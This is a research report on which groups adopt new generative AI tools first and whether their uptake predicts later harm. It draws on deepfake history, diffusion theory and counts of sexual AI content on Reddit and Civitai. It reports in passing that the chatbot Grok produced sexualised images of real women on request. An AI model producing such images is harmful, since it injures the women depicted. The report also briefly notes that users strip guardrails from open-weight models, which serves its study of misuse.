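# Who Adopts New AI Capabilities First, and What That Means for Forecasting Harm

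## Adoption, misuse and harm: the question and its terms

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Some groups adopt new generative capabilities well before others, and people often say that pornographers, spammers, fraudsters and hobbyists are the first. If so, tracking who uses a new tool and how fast their numbers grow might give warning of harm early enough to act.

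The best-known case began on Reddit in late 2017, when a user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had swapped celebrities' faces onto the performers. *Deepfakes*, by the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), called this use "the tip of the iceberg" and went on to discuss elections, diplomacy and war. Much of the early policy debate also turned to those subjects, according to *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026), although a 2019 census covered by Vice put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at 96%. It was easier to identify the early adopters than to work out what their arrival meant for everyone else.

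### Four events

Discussions of AI misuse often treat four events as one: a capability appears, a population gets access to it, people in that population adopt it, and harm becomes widespread. In the deepfake case, these events were quite clearly distinct.

The capability came out of research. In 1997, Christoph Bregler's Video Rewrite system made recorded speakers appear to mouth new words, and twenty years later researchers at the University of Washington did something similar with footage of Barack Obama. Chesney and Citron took the Obama work as a sign that universities and companies might develop the capability before governments.

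Public access came in steps. The Reddit user had built his face-swapping program from open-source software. Such programs train an encoder network to reduce a picture of a face to a compact description of its features and pose, and a decoder network to redraw one particular person from such a description. Running an actor's encoded frames through a celebrity's decoder produces the celebrity's face with the actor's expression. Doing this took some skill. In early January 2018, another Reddit user posted FakeApp, which made the job far easier, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*. Later that month, The Next Web (2018) reported that technical difficulty had until then kept out most amateurs, and that the Reddit community had grown to 15,000 members in six weeks. Harm at scale took longer. About a year later, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), deepfake pornography had spread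 far beyond Reddit, and easily available apps could "strip" the clothes from a photograph of any woman.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, draw a similar distinction for AI that could do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They separate whether a capability exists from its deployment in widely used products, and both of these from measurable effects on society, because forecasters who seem to disagree are sometimes predicting different stages. The gaps between stages vary widely. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, likewise separates methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, and stresses how far a model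 is from a product. For misuse, it makes sense to treat access as a separate event, because it is the one a developer controls most directly.

Sometimes the gaps almost disappear. Mahr writes that in early 2026 the chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real women on request, and that hundreds of them spread across the social network X within days. Grok and the audience for the images were both on X, so adoption and wide circulation happened at nearly the same time.

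Who gets access depends heavily on how a developer releases a model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and alter it, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on extra data to suit the model to a particular task. With a closed service, the company can watch for misuse, shut accounts and tighten its guardrails, which are the training, filters and account rules meant to keep people from using a model for harm. It can also use staged deployment, which means releasing the model to successively wider groups and adjusting between steps.

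Few of these safeguards work when users run their own copy of a model, because they can remove the filters and try to fine-tune away the refusals. Developers can make this harder by filtering the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that material than the usual later-stage methods did. But the same document puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Guardrails on a closed model may therefore delay misuse of a given capability by months, and once an open version is released, nobody has a central record of who is using it.

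### Early shares and later numbers

The claim that abusers "lead" may mean that an abuser was the first to use the tool, that abuse made up the largest share of early use, or that abusers are the largest group of users. These differences matter for forecasting, and some invented figures show how large they can be.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Share making abusive content | 30% | 1% |
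| Users making abusive content | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone else | 7,000 | 99,000,000 |

The abusive share falls thirtyfold, but the number of abusive users rises more than three-hundredfold because the total number of users grows ten-thousandfold. The number of abusive users rises whenever the total grows by a bigger factor than the share shrinks. A commentator who tracked only the share would report that the tool was becoming respectable. The later total is plausible, given how quickly ChatGPT reached it.

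Even at the start, harmless users outnumber abusive ones by more than two to one, but abusers are heavily over-represented. If all the early users stay and keep their habits, 0.3% of the eventual abusers were there at the beginning, compared with about 0.007% of everyone else, so an abuser is about 42 times as likely to be an early adopter. The other 99.7% of abusers arrived later, so it is correct to say both that abusers flocked to the tool early and that nearly all of them were latecomers.

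Real cases rarely come with figures this complete. Often they lack the denominator, the total against which to compare a count. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reports that the Reddit forum had nearly 90,000 subscribers when the site closed it in February 2018, but subscribers are an audience, and the figure doesn't show how many of them ever made a video. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That count of victims doesn't show whether a few prolific makers or many occasional ones were responsible, and a government would want to respond differently to each.

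### Illicit users and awkward ones

Illicit use is use that breaks the law, abuses someone or breaks the provider's rules. Non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images or videos of real people made or shared without their consent, is clearly illicit. Drawing sexual images of imaginary adults and having a romantic role-play with a chatbot are not illicit in themselves, although many institutions find such customers awkward.

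Early deepfake users were also a mixed group. The Next Web noted on 31 January 2018 that many Redditors were using the technology to put the actor Nicolas Cage into films he had not appeared in. When Reddit closed the main forum a week later, Vice found "safe for work" offshoots still running. Pornographic face-swaps of celebrities were abuse because the celebrities had not consented, so evidence that this pornography came first is also evidence that abuse came first. The same inference fails for erotic fiction or drawings of invented people, where the early arrival of adult content is not evidence about abuse.

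Because the category depends on providers' rules, it also changes when the rules do. One Reddit forum had for years hosted Photoshopped pictures of celebrities' faces on pornographic performers, and Reddit shut it only after rewriting its policy on 7 February 2018. A count of rule violations might have been low that January and high in February, even though the pictures were just as abusive before the change. Rules also differ between companies. If one bans all erotica and another permits it, the same writer breaks the rules on only one of the services, so a high rate of violations among early users may partly reflect strict rules.

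### Two claims

This report tests two claims. The first is that illicit users adopt a new capability before most other people do. The second is that their adoption predicts later harm, so measuring it gives a usable forecast.

Informed opinion is split on whether illicit users adopt new AI capabilities first. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), Europol's assessment of online crime, warns that accessible AI tools let cybercriminals lower the barrier to entry and scale up their operations, and that police face a widening "velocity gap". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), one of the first empirical studies of how the cybercrime underground has adopted generative AI, found plenty of interest but no significant fall in the skill that newcomers need, and no serious disruption to established criminal business. Where it did find adoption, most was of mainstream, legitimate products, and guardrails seemed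 to be having a real effect. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on the barrier to entry. The study probably deserves more weight on that point because it looked directly at what people in the underground were doing, though police see cases that researchers do not.

Some people who work on abuse professionally believe the claim about prediction. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) drew on interviews with staff who work against online harms. They expected more harm, partly because people were adopting the tools so quickly. One of them worried that too much of the discussion was about the next few years when the present harm was already obvious. In late 2019, an article in Quartz explicitly claimed that women are the first target of attacks that later damage the wider political system. Its main example was Gamergate, a harassment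 campaign against women in the games industry whose tactics, the article argued, resurfaced in the 2016 American election.

That argument is more about people and tactics than about a tool, and it could hold even if the technology never moved from pornography into politics. It is weaker as evidence about the technology, because the video of the politician Nancy Pelosi that finally got Congress's attention in 2019 was, as Quartz acknowledged, an ordinary recording slowed down.

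Illicit users may come first and their arrival may still predict very little. Their use may hit a low ceiling, the level at which an adoption curve flattens out, and remain a small nuisance. In the invented example above, a million more abusers could have followed the first 3,000, or none. Later harm may also just resemble the early harm. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, written when slightly altered images of women were spreading on X, looks back to 2017 and concludes that deepfakes have been used mainly to harass and degrade women throughout. In that case, early use predicted the kind of harm and its victims fairly well, but it was a poor guide to the effects on elections that worried commentators.

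If illicit users adopt nearly every new capability early, the fact that they have adopted one doesn't help anyone tell whether it is dangerous. Any useful signal would have to come from how many of them adopt it, how fast they do so, or what they manage to do with it. If criminals instead lag and mostly pick up mainstream products, uptake among ordinary users might be the better thing to watch.

### What a leading indicator must do

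An adoption curve plots the number or share of a population using a capability over time. To be a leading indicator of harm, it has to change before the harm does, do so reliably, and leave enough time to act. Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and harm at scale, and how long it needs to be depends on who has to respond.

Membership in the Reddit forum met the requirement to move early, growing from 15,000 to nearly 90,000 in about two weeks, well before the stripping apps were common. The growth stopped because Reddit closed the forum. It would have been badly mistaken to treat the last membership count as a ceiling, because the forum's makers were already setting up on Discord channels and their own websites, where no single count could track them.

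Whether a warning leaves time to act depends on who has to act. Reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found the videos in December 2017, early enough for Reddit to ban them about two months later. The warning came too late for Virginia's legislature, whose ban on AI-generated pornography took effect in July 2019, when the apps were already in circulation. A company practising staged deployment needs a lead time longer than the interval between release steps. With open weights, the warning has to come before publication, because nobody can recall the copies.

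Reliability is harder to judge from one case, and it is easy to overrate because people remember the tools that abusers adopted early and that later caused harm. A fair test would also count the tools that abusers tried and dropped, and the harms that occurred without early adoption by abusers.

Several kinds of evidence bear on all this, and each sits closest to a different part of the sequence from capability to harm.

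| Evidence | What it records | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and earlier technologies | Reasons why some groups would move sooner | Adoption |
| Counts of sexual images and videos | Items online, seldom the people who made them | Adoption |
| Detection of AI-written text | Estimated share of emails or documents that AI wrote | Adoption |
| Criminal forums | Talk, advice and goods for sale | Interest and adoption |
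| Usage records and surveys | What users do, or report doing | Adoption |
| Abuse reports, incident collections and crime statistics | Harm that someone noticed and reported | Harm |
| Staged and open releases | What people did when availability changed | Access |

The evidence is thinnest on harm, the last stage after adoption and misuse, where forecasters need it most. Bengio and colleagues found that most knowledge of harm from AI-generated fakes comes from incident databases, with few systematic measurements or population-level studies. They also found that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

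## Why some groups adopt first: theories and earlier technologies

Researchers were studying who adopts new things first long before generative AI, and much of the early work was about farmers. By the mid-1950s, American agricultural researchers had found that the people who tried a new seed or method years before their neighbours tended to have larger farms, more education, more money and more appetite for risk. The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised this research in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sorted adopters into five categories by how early they adopted: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%).

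Rogers set those percentages by cutting a bell curve at fixed distances from its average, so the first 2.5% of people to adopt any innovation are its innovators by definition. The interesting question is who they are. Most writing about AI misuse uses "early adopters" more loosely, to mean anyone in Rogers's first two groups.

Rogers also listed five attributes that speed uptake. People adopt a new thing sooner when it is clearly better than what they have (relative advantage), fits what they already do (compatibility), is easy to use (low complexity), is cheap to try (trialability) and produces results that others can see (observability). Face-swapping software did well on nearly all of these once FakeApp made it easy to use. It was cheap to try, people could see the results on Reddit, and faked celebrity pictures were already familiar there.

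Wealthy farmers could try an unproven seed because they could survive a bad harvest. People who lose very little when an attempt fails can also take such risks, which is one reason to expect spammers to be early adopters.

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, gave a different reason in a 1986 paper on what he called lead users. These people have a need months or years before the rest of the market does, and they would benefit so much from meeting it that they often build the solution themselves. The Reddit user who assembled a face-swapping program from open-source parts fits the second part of that description but probably not the first, because most people never came to want pornographic face-swaps. Lead users are a good guide to a market only if other people later want the same thing, so an abuser can be inventive and early without others following.

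### The shape of the curve

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned these ideas into an equation in 1969:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

Here t is the time since launch, F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by then, f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing, and 1 − F(t) is the share who have yet to adopt. The left side is the chance, per unit of time, that someone who has not yet adopted does so now. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that chance that comes from advertising or need for the product and doesn't depend on other adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing adopters draw in the rest. Multiplying F(t) by m, the number of people who will ever adopt, gives the number who have adopted by time t, but m is hard to estimate from early data.

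Typical values for consumer products are around 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, about 3.6% of eventual adopters have the product after one year and 15% after three, and new adoptions peak a little after six years. Suppose a small group already badly wants what the product offers, so that its p is 0.15, and its members copy only each other. About 17% of that group would adopt in the first year and 52% within three. If the group makes up 1% of eventual users, it would be about 4% of users at the end of year one, which is still a small minority but more than four times its eventual share.

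Bass's "innovators" adopt without being influenced by others, and they do so throughout the product's life, so they are not the same group as Rogers's innovators, who are the first 2.5% to adopt. Bass's basic model also assumes that the product doesn't change. That works for a refrigerator, but generative models have improved every few months, and people differ in how good a tool has to be before it is worth using.

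### Who can live with errors

A simple model shows why. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a user gains b from each correct output and loses h from each error, and the tool is wrong a fraction e of the time. The average gain per output is (1 − e)b − eh, so use pays if

e < b / (b + h)

A spammer loses almost nothing from an error, because a garbled message goes to someone who would probably have ignored it anyway. The highest error rate a spammer can tolerate is therefore close to 100%, and a tool that is wrong 20% of the time still delivers 80% of the possible benefit. For a firm that loses 50 times as much from an error as it gains from a correct answer, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%. At a 20% error rate, the firm would lose an average of 9.2 times the benefit of a correct answer on each output. If the error rate halved every six months, the firm would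 start using the tool about 20 months after the spammer.

The loss h includes only what the user loses, not the time that recipients waste on spam or the distress of a woman whose face someone has put into a video. Anonymity lowers h further. A person working from a throwaway account risks only the account, while a company risks losing customers and perhaps a lawsuit. Before producing any output, firms also face compliance costs that a teenager with a laptop does not, such as legal review and checks on how a supplier handles data.

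Guardrails have the opposite effect, because refusals reduce b for illicit users in particular and account bans raise their h. On a well-guarded closed service, this could make illicit users adopt later than everyone else. Guardrails would matter much less with an open-weight model.

Some users can check the output. If checking catches every error and takes effort worth c per output, use is worthwhile whenever (1 − e)b is greater than c, however large h is. At a 20% error rate, this means c must be less than 80% of the benefit of a correct output. Programmers can often run a piece of code to see whether it works, so they might well adopt as early as spammers do.

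Fraudsters also differ from each other. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain money or data, perhaps after weeks of preparation. One wrong name can waste all that preparation, so the balance of risk and benefit for this criminal looks more like the cautious firm's than the spammer's.

The model's weak point is b, which has to mean the gain over what the user already has. A spammer with a template that works may gain almost nothing from a better one. Learning a new tool also takes time, and a small improvement may never make up for it. Users who can tolerate many errors are able to adopt early, but that tolerance alone doesn't give them a reason to.

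### Why criminals might come late

People who study cybercrime have built a theory around that objection. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treated cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and asked what lets a new kind of crime start, grow and level off. Their account has six stages:

1. Preconditions make the crime possible at all.
2. Barriers to entry, such as skill or equipment, keep most people out until someone lowers them.
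3. Criminals compete to find pathways to scale beyond the first experiments.
4. Bottlenecks hold back growth.
5. Defenders are absent, or something frustrates their efforts.
6. Saturation, including competition for the same resources, sets a limit.

Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, fits this sequence fairly well, and none of the steps required a technical breakthrough. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, describe sellers who removed much of the barrier to entry by supplying the malware, the dashboards and the storage for stolen data, so that a buyer only has to deliver the program, set a price and collect. Gangs found a pathway to scale by targeting companies instead of individuals. One bottleneck was that many victims couldn't work out how to pay in Bitcoin, so some gangs set up customer service to help them.

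Most criminals have good reason to wait until a legitimate industry has made a technology cheap and reliable before adopting it. A gang cannot raise venture capital, so it funds experiments from its profits, which the researchers' summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares to running a start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* adds that information spreads poorly in the underground, that nobody protects new ventures from predatory rivals, and that the police and well-paid legitimate jobs take away skilled people. The argument is weaker for groups backed by a state.

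The history of hacking mostly supports this. Collier and Clayton found that criminals very rarely create truly new kinds of attack. Academics and security professionals discover and publish them, or states discover them and keep them secret. Many never come into wide use. Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a chip, was famous among researchers, but nobody has used it at scale. Phishing kits, ready-made packages for collecting passwords on fake websites, had barely changed in 15 years. The teenagers who broke into the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 used a method that existed before they were born, although the company called them very smart.

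That episode also helps explain why criminals have a reputation for being ahead. Attackers want to look skilled, victims want to look unlucky rather than careless, and security firms have products to sell. The share of frauds that American judges treated as "sophisticated" rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013. Collier and Clayton cite legal research that attributes the rise to judges applying the label more loosely, not to cleverer fraud.

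Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of web servers, and a 2021 flaw in the logging software Log4j were exceptions. Both were trivial to exploit and present in a huge number of systems, and attackers were using them at scale within hours.

The exceptions suggest that how late criminals adopt a technology depends more on its difficulty than on its age. Chatbots were new in 2022, but anyone who could type could use one, so criminals could adopt them at once without doing any research of their own. Adapting a model to write malware is much closer to Rowhammer in difficulty. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* similarly distinguishes harm that takes specialist effort from harm that a public model enables without modification, such as Grok's sexualised images. It also warns that laboratory tests, in which researchers get around a model's guardrails and measure what it can do, are poor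 predictors of what criminals will adopt. Criminals may prefer an older script because it is cheaper.

If this is right, we should expect criminals to use AI first for the dull parts of their business, such as translation, customer messages and administration, where legitimate companies are already paying for better tools. The forum evidence gives this considerable support.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

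Violent groups are a harder test of the idea that criminals borrow mature tools, because their members accept risks that would deter a fraudster. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), the international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments control expensive inventions such as nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which hobbyists and ordinary customers can buy a technology and find new uses for it. Her book *Power to the People* argues that open technologies are the ones that spread to terrorists and insurgents. According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, she looks for technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and "no longer cutting-edge". The last trait fits well with the idea that criminals borrow mature tools.

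Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in construction and mining. Americans could buy it easily, and in Oregon it cost 36 cents a pound. The reviews of Cronin's book in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) describe what followed. Imitators brought out as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to regulate a product that railways and mines depended on. Armies had little use for dynamite because it was too unstable for long-range artillery, so anarchists and revolutionaries got ahead of them in making small bombs. Industry adopted it first, then violent groups, then the military. Bombings eventually hit 52 countries, and according to History News Network their locations mirrored the spread of dynamite production.

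The Soviet Union adopted the AK-47 assault rifle in 1948 and kept it secret, withholding it even from its ally North Korea during the Korean War. Exports began in 1956, and within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and other countries were making the rifle or a variant of it. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. Cronin thinks the rifle was one of several causes of the increase. The rifle had existed for eight years before insurgents could get it in any number. In both cases, wide access would have been a much better warning than the invention.

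Cronin's list has serious problems as a forecasting rule. Deborah Avant, a reviewer in the roundtable, pointed out that nearly all the traits that help violent users also help beneficial ones. A cheap, simple and portable technology will spread widely, but those traits don't show whether abusers will be among the first to adopt it. Avant also wondered why the book examined these two weapons and not others. Both spread enormously, and a rule drawn only from successes cannot show how often violent groups had no interest in a cheap and simple technology. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review objects that an explosive and a rifle were lethal from the start, which makes them awkward models for social media or 3D printing. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin accepts that most terrorist attacks still use familiar tools, including guns, bombs, vehicles and knives.

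### Pornography and earlier media

Pornographers are the most popular example of a group that adopts first. There is plenty of support for the modest claim that erotic material is among the first uses of any new medium. Pornography was a business within about half a century of Gutenberg's press, and a London dealer arrested in 1874 had 130,000 photographs. The bolder claim is that pornography causes everyone else to adopt the medium. Benes argues this in *How porn has been secretly behind the rise of the internet*, crediting pornographers with popularising video recorders, e-commerce, streaming and the internet.

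The historian Jonathan Coopersmith, who has done much of the scholarly work on this subject, argues in *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (2000) that pornography got people interested in new devices while they were still expensive, because the devices offered more privacy and easier access. His strongest evidence is on home video, and American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025) summarises this evidence. Sexually explicit tapes reached American shops in 1977, a year before ordinary Hollywood films. They made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold over the next few years, but under 25% by the mid-1980s.

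These are shares of recorded tapes, not of what people did with their machines. In a 1984 case about Sony's recorder, the US Supreme Court relied on a finding that the average owner mainly used it to record television programmes and watch them later. Fewer than 1% of American households had a video recorder in 1979, according to the writer Patchen Barss, quoted in Digital Trends. Barss believes that buyers of pornography kept the manufacturers going in those years by paying high prices. That is plausible, but people who bought recorders for television paid those prices too.

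Sales of explicit tapes grew even as their share of the market fell. By 1985, about a fifth of American households had a video recorder. If each household had kept buying tapes at the same rate, sales of explicit tapes would have grown roughly tenfold while their market share halved.

Sony's refusal to allow pornography on Betamax probably wasn't why the format lost to VHS, though that is the best-known story about home video. Stanford University's *Pornography and Technology* repeats it as a reason people often give, while the Internet History Podcast calls it an urban legend. Barss investigated and also concluded that it was a myth. The first Betamax tapes held one hour and VHS tapes held two, so by Barss's account makers of pornography preferred VHS for the same reason as everybody else. This explanation may be a little too simple, since Sony soon introduced a longer-playing mode and VHS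 also had more manufacturers behind it. But if all kinds of buyers preferred VHS, the pornographers' choice did very little to help it win.

The evidence on payments and web video is thinner. American Heritage credits pornographers with some of the systems that verify online payments and with an early lead in internet videoconferencing. One company, Virtual Dreams, was putting half of its $700,000 monthly profit into better interactive technology. These examples show that the industry was an early and demanding customer, and sometimes a developer, but not that online shops or video calls would have arrived noticeably later without it. The internet itself came from research that the American government funded from the 1960s through the 1980s, according to Cronin.

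*An age-old trade at the cutting edge*, an article in The Independent from the early years of the web, claimed that pornographers had "unerringly picked winning media". This is an example of survivorship bias, which means drawing a conclusion only from the cases that lasted. People remember VHS and the web because they won, but seldom think of Minitel, the French network that put text services on home terminals in the 1980s. Between a third and a half of Minitel's early traffic was sexual, and it eventually lost out to the web. Several American pornography studios also backed HD DVD in 2007, the year before its main manufacturer abandoned it.

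Suppose that 20 new media appear, pornographers try all of them, and five succeed. Pornography would have been present at the start of the 15 failures as well as the five successes, so an investor could not have used its arrival to predict which media would last.

Coopersmith's record shows that a group with a strong existing demand, a wish for privacy and little concern about quality can be an early and prominent adopter of a technology, and that its share falls as others adopt it. For example, American Heritage reports that in the 1950s, when an answering machine cost $800, prostitutes were the main people buying them for the home. But most of Coopersmith's record concerns legal material that adults chose to buy, so it is much weaker evidence about abuse.

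### Predictions for each group

These theories agree about some groups and conflict over others. The table gives what seems the most reasonable prediction for each one when a new generative tool appears.

| Group | Reasons to be early | Reasons to be late | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Enjoy tinkering; errors cost little | Limited money and hardware | Among the first |
| Makers and buyers of adult content | Existing demand; privacy | Providers' rules | Early, with a falling share |
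| Makers of non-consensual intimate imagery | Existing demand; anonymity | Guardrails and the law | Early wherever guardrails are weak |
| Bulk spammers | Errors cost almost nothing | Old templates still work | Unclear |
| Targeted fraudsters | Large gain from each success | One mistake can ruin an attempt | Later than spammers, unless they check the output |
| Cybercrime gangs | Can borrow finished products | Little capital; older tools work | Early with easy mainstream tools, late with specialist ones |
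| Ordinary firms | Large possible gains | Liability and compliance | Late, except where checking is cheap |
| Violent groups | Will accept danger | Familiar weapons work | Late, once a tool is cheap and common |

None of the theories predicts how many people will eventually adopt or how much harm each of them will do. Nobody has good figures for b or h in a fraud gang, so anyone can choose values afterward that make the error-tolerance model fit almost any order of adoption. The six-stage account has a similar weakness, because someone can always blame a bottleneck when a crime fails to grow.

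Bulk spam is the most useful case for telling the theories apart. If spammers took up AI writing tools well before office workers did, the main reason was probably that they cared little about errors. If they were slower, even with free chatbots available, their old templates were probably good enough, as we would expect from Anderson and colleagues' account.

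## Counts of sexual images and videos made with AI

If generative AI follows the pattern of home video, sexual material should appear soon after a new tool does, then make up a falling share of what people produce with it. Researchers have tested this by counting images, videos and models online. Their counts are more direct evidence than theory, but a few people can post many items, and the totals depend heavily on where the researchers looked.

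### The 2019 deepfake census

The claim that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold tools for detecting fakes. Deeptrace counted 7,964 deepfake videos in December 2018 and 14,678 seven months later, a rise of 84%. At that rate the number would double about every eight months.

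The team found websites dedicated to deepfake pornography through Google and through links on deepfake forums, and used a program to list every video on five of the largest. On the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites, they searched for "deepfake" and recorded the number of results. That didn't work on YouTube, where the same search brought up videos about deepfakes, so they counted only videos from channels that published mostly deepfakes.

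The dedicated sites had 13,254 videos and the mainstream pornography sites had 802. Together they had 14,056 videos, or 96% of the total. The remaining 622 videos were of other kinds.

This method was much better at finding pornography than other videos, because a dedicated site keeps all its videos in one place, while the search would have missed a comic face-swap on an ordinary YouTube channel. Even so, the pornographic share is fairly robust. It would fall to 90% if Deeptrace had overlooked 940 harmless videos, and to 50% only if it had overlooked more than 13,400. The census also missed anything people sent each other privately, and some of the videos it counted from two dedicated sites may have been made without AI.

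In a 2023 count by the company Home Security Heroes, the share was 98%. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) cites this as a sign that the trend had intensified, but a difference of two percentage points between two companies' counts is weak evidence of that. If the later count also relied on pornography sites, it would have the same bias as the first.

Neither percentage is a share of the people who used face-swapping software. Deeptrace found 20 online communities for making deepfakes, 13 of which published their membership figures. Those 13 had 95,791 members in total, though some people were probably counted more than once. Among the dedicated sites for which Deeptrace had figures, the four largest had received 134 million views. So the audience was large, but nobody knows how many people were making the videos.

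### Open-weight video models

Face-swapping alters an existing video, whereas newer models can generate a whole clip from a photograph or a written description. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) investigated which open-weight video models people use most for sexual content.

The researchers chose ten families of models with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025 on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. They then looked at over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which gave no usable search totals. They kept six Reddit forums (three for sexual content and three for general AI art and video), the model-sharing site Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models. They searched each one for every model's name and recorded the number of hits. For each model, they divided its share of the sexual hits by its share of the non-sexual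 hits, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more prominent in sexual settings than elsewhere.

Kamachee and colleagues single out four families as disproportionately sexual in their use:

| Model family | Share of sexual hits, Reddit | Share of non-sexual hits, Reddit | Ratio, Reddit | Ratio, models on Civitai and the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% | 15.8% | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% | 24.0% | 1.90 | 0.89 |
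| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% | 8.7% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% | 10.9% | 0.04 | 2.33 |

The first two families account for 86% of the sexual hits on Reddit but only 40% of the non-sexual ones, which is good evidence that sexual use is concentrated in a few models. The evidence is weaker for the other two, because LTX-Video hardly appears in Reddit's sexual forums and HunyuanVideo exceeds 1 only in a third comparison, of videos on Civitai. Wan 2.x is the only family above 1 in all three comparisons.

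The 40% is Wan's share of the hits from sexual forums, not the share of Wan's use that is sexual. The published percentages can't establish the latter, because each column adds up to 100% across the ten families, whatever the total number of hits. If the sexual forums returned 1,000 hits and the general forums 10,000, Wan would have about 401 sexual hits and 1,579 others, so 20% of its hits would be sexual. If both sets of forums returned 10,000 hits, the figure would be 72%.

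Search hits are also a crude measure of use. A hit might be a finished video, a request for help or a complaint, and some of the search terms, such as "Wan" and "SVD", are short enough to match unrelated posts. Using the hits to study abuse also requires assuming that the models popular for sexual content are popular for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues make this assumption openly, because searching for non-consensual imagery would be unethical and legally risky, and they acknowledge that sexual cartoons weaken it. The counts also don't distinguish clips of invented adults from clips of real women.

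Grok provides a partial test of the measure. In November 2025, the same Reddit method gave Grok's video tool a ratio of only 0.58. A wave of sexualised pictures from Grok's image editor began in late December and peaked at 7,751 images in an hour. This isn't quite a failed prediction, because the editor is a different feature, but ranking tools by search hits would have directed attention away from Grok.

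### What people post on Civitai

Civitai is better for measuring shares because it rates the images its users post, including safe ones. Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 40.6 million images and found that the share rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. An earlier study they cite found shares of 56% in October 2023 and 73% in April 2024, so the rise was fairly steady.

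This is the reverse of what happened with videotapes. Safe images were the majority at first, and adult material overtook them later.

"Not safe for work" covers more than pornography. When Wagner and Cetinic compare pictures of women and men, they count everything above the mildest of the site's five ratings, and the second mildest includes revealing clothes and light gore. They also warn that automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men.

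Wagner and Cetinic attribute much of the rise to the site's rewards, since users can tip creators in a virtual currency and popular content gets more attention. People who wanted landscapes or logos may also have moved to commercial services that are easier to use but don't allow nudity, which would raise the sexual share on Civitai even if nobody made more sexual images. Either explanation would fit the percentages, and both may well be true.

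Requests on the site followed a similar trend. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 public offers to pay for images, videos or models, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. By September 2024, requests for adult content had passed half of the weekly total. They made up 69% of requests for video, the newest of the main formats, compared with 49% of requests for images.

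About 7% of the requests (323) were for depictions of real people, and 24 of those were openly sexual. The great majority of adult requests were therefore for invented people or characters, and are not evidence of abuse. The count of 24 is probably too low, because the site's rules gave people a reason to be discreet.

### Models of real people

Most of the files on Civitai are adapters, small add-ons that steer a general image model towards a particular style, character or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wagner and Cetinic used the site's own flag for real people and counted 33,804 adapters,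 or 15% of all those on the site. The two counts are close even though they used different markers, which makes the total quite credible.

It is much harder to say what people did with these files, because outside researchers cannot see what someone makes with a model after downloading it. In a smaller set of 2,083 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" but only 0.2% had the tag "nude". Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but allowed models of those people, so makers had good reason not to advertise a sexual purpose.

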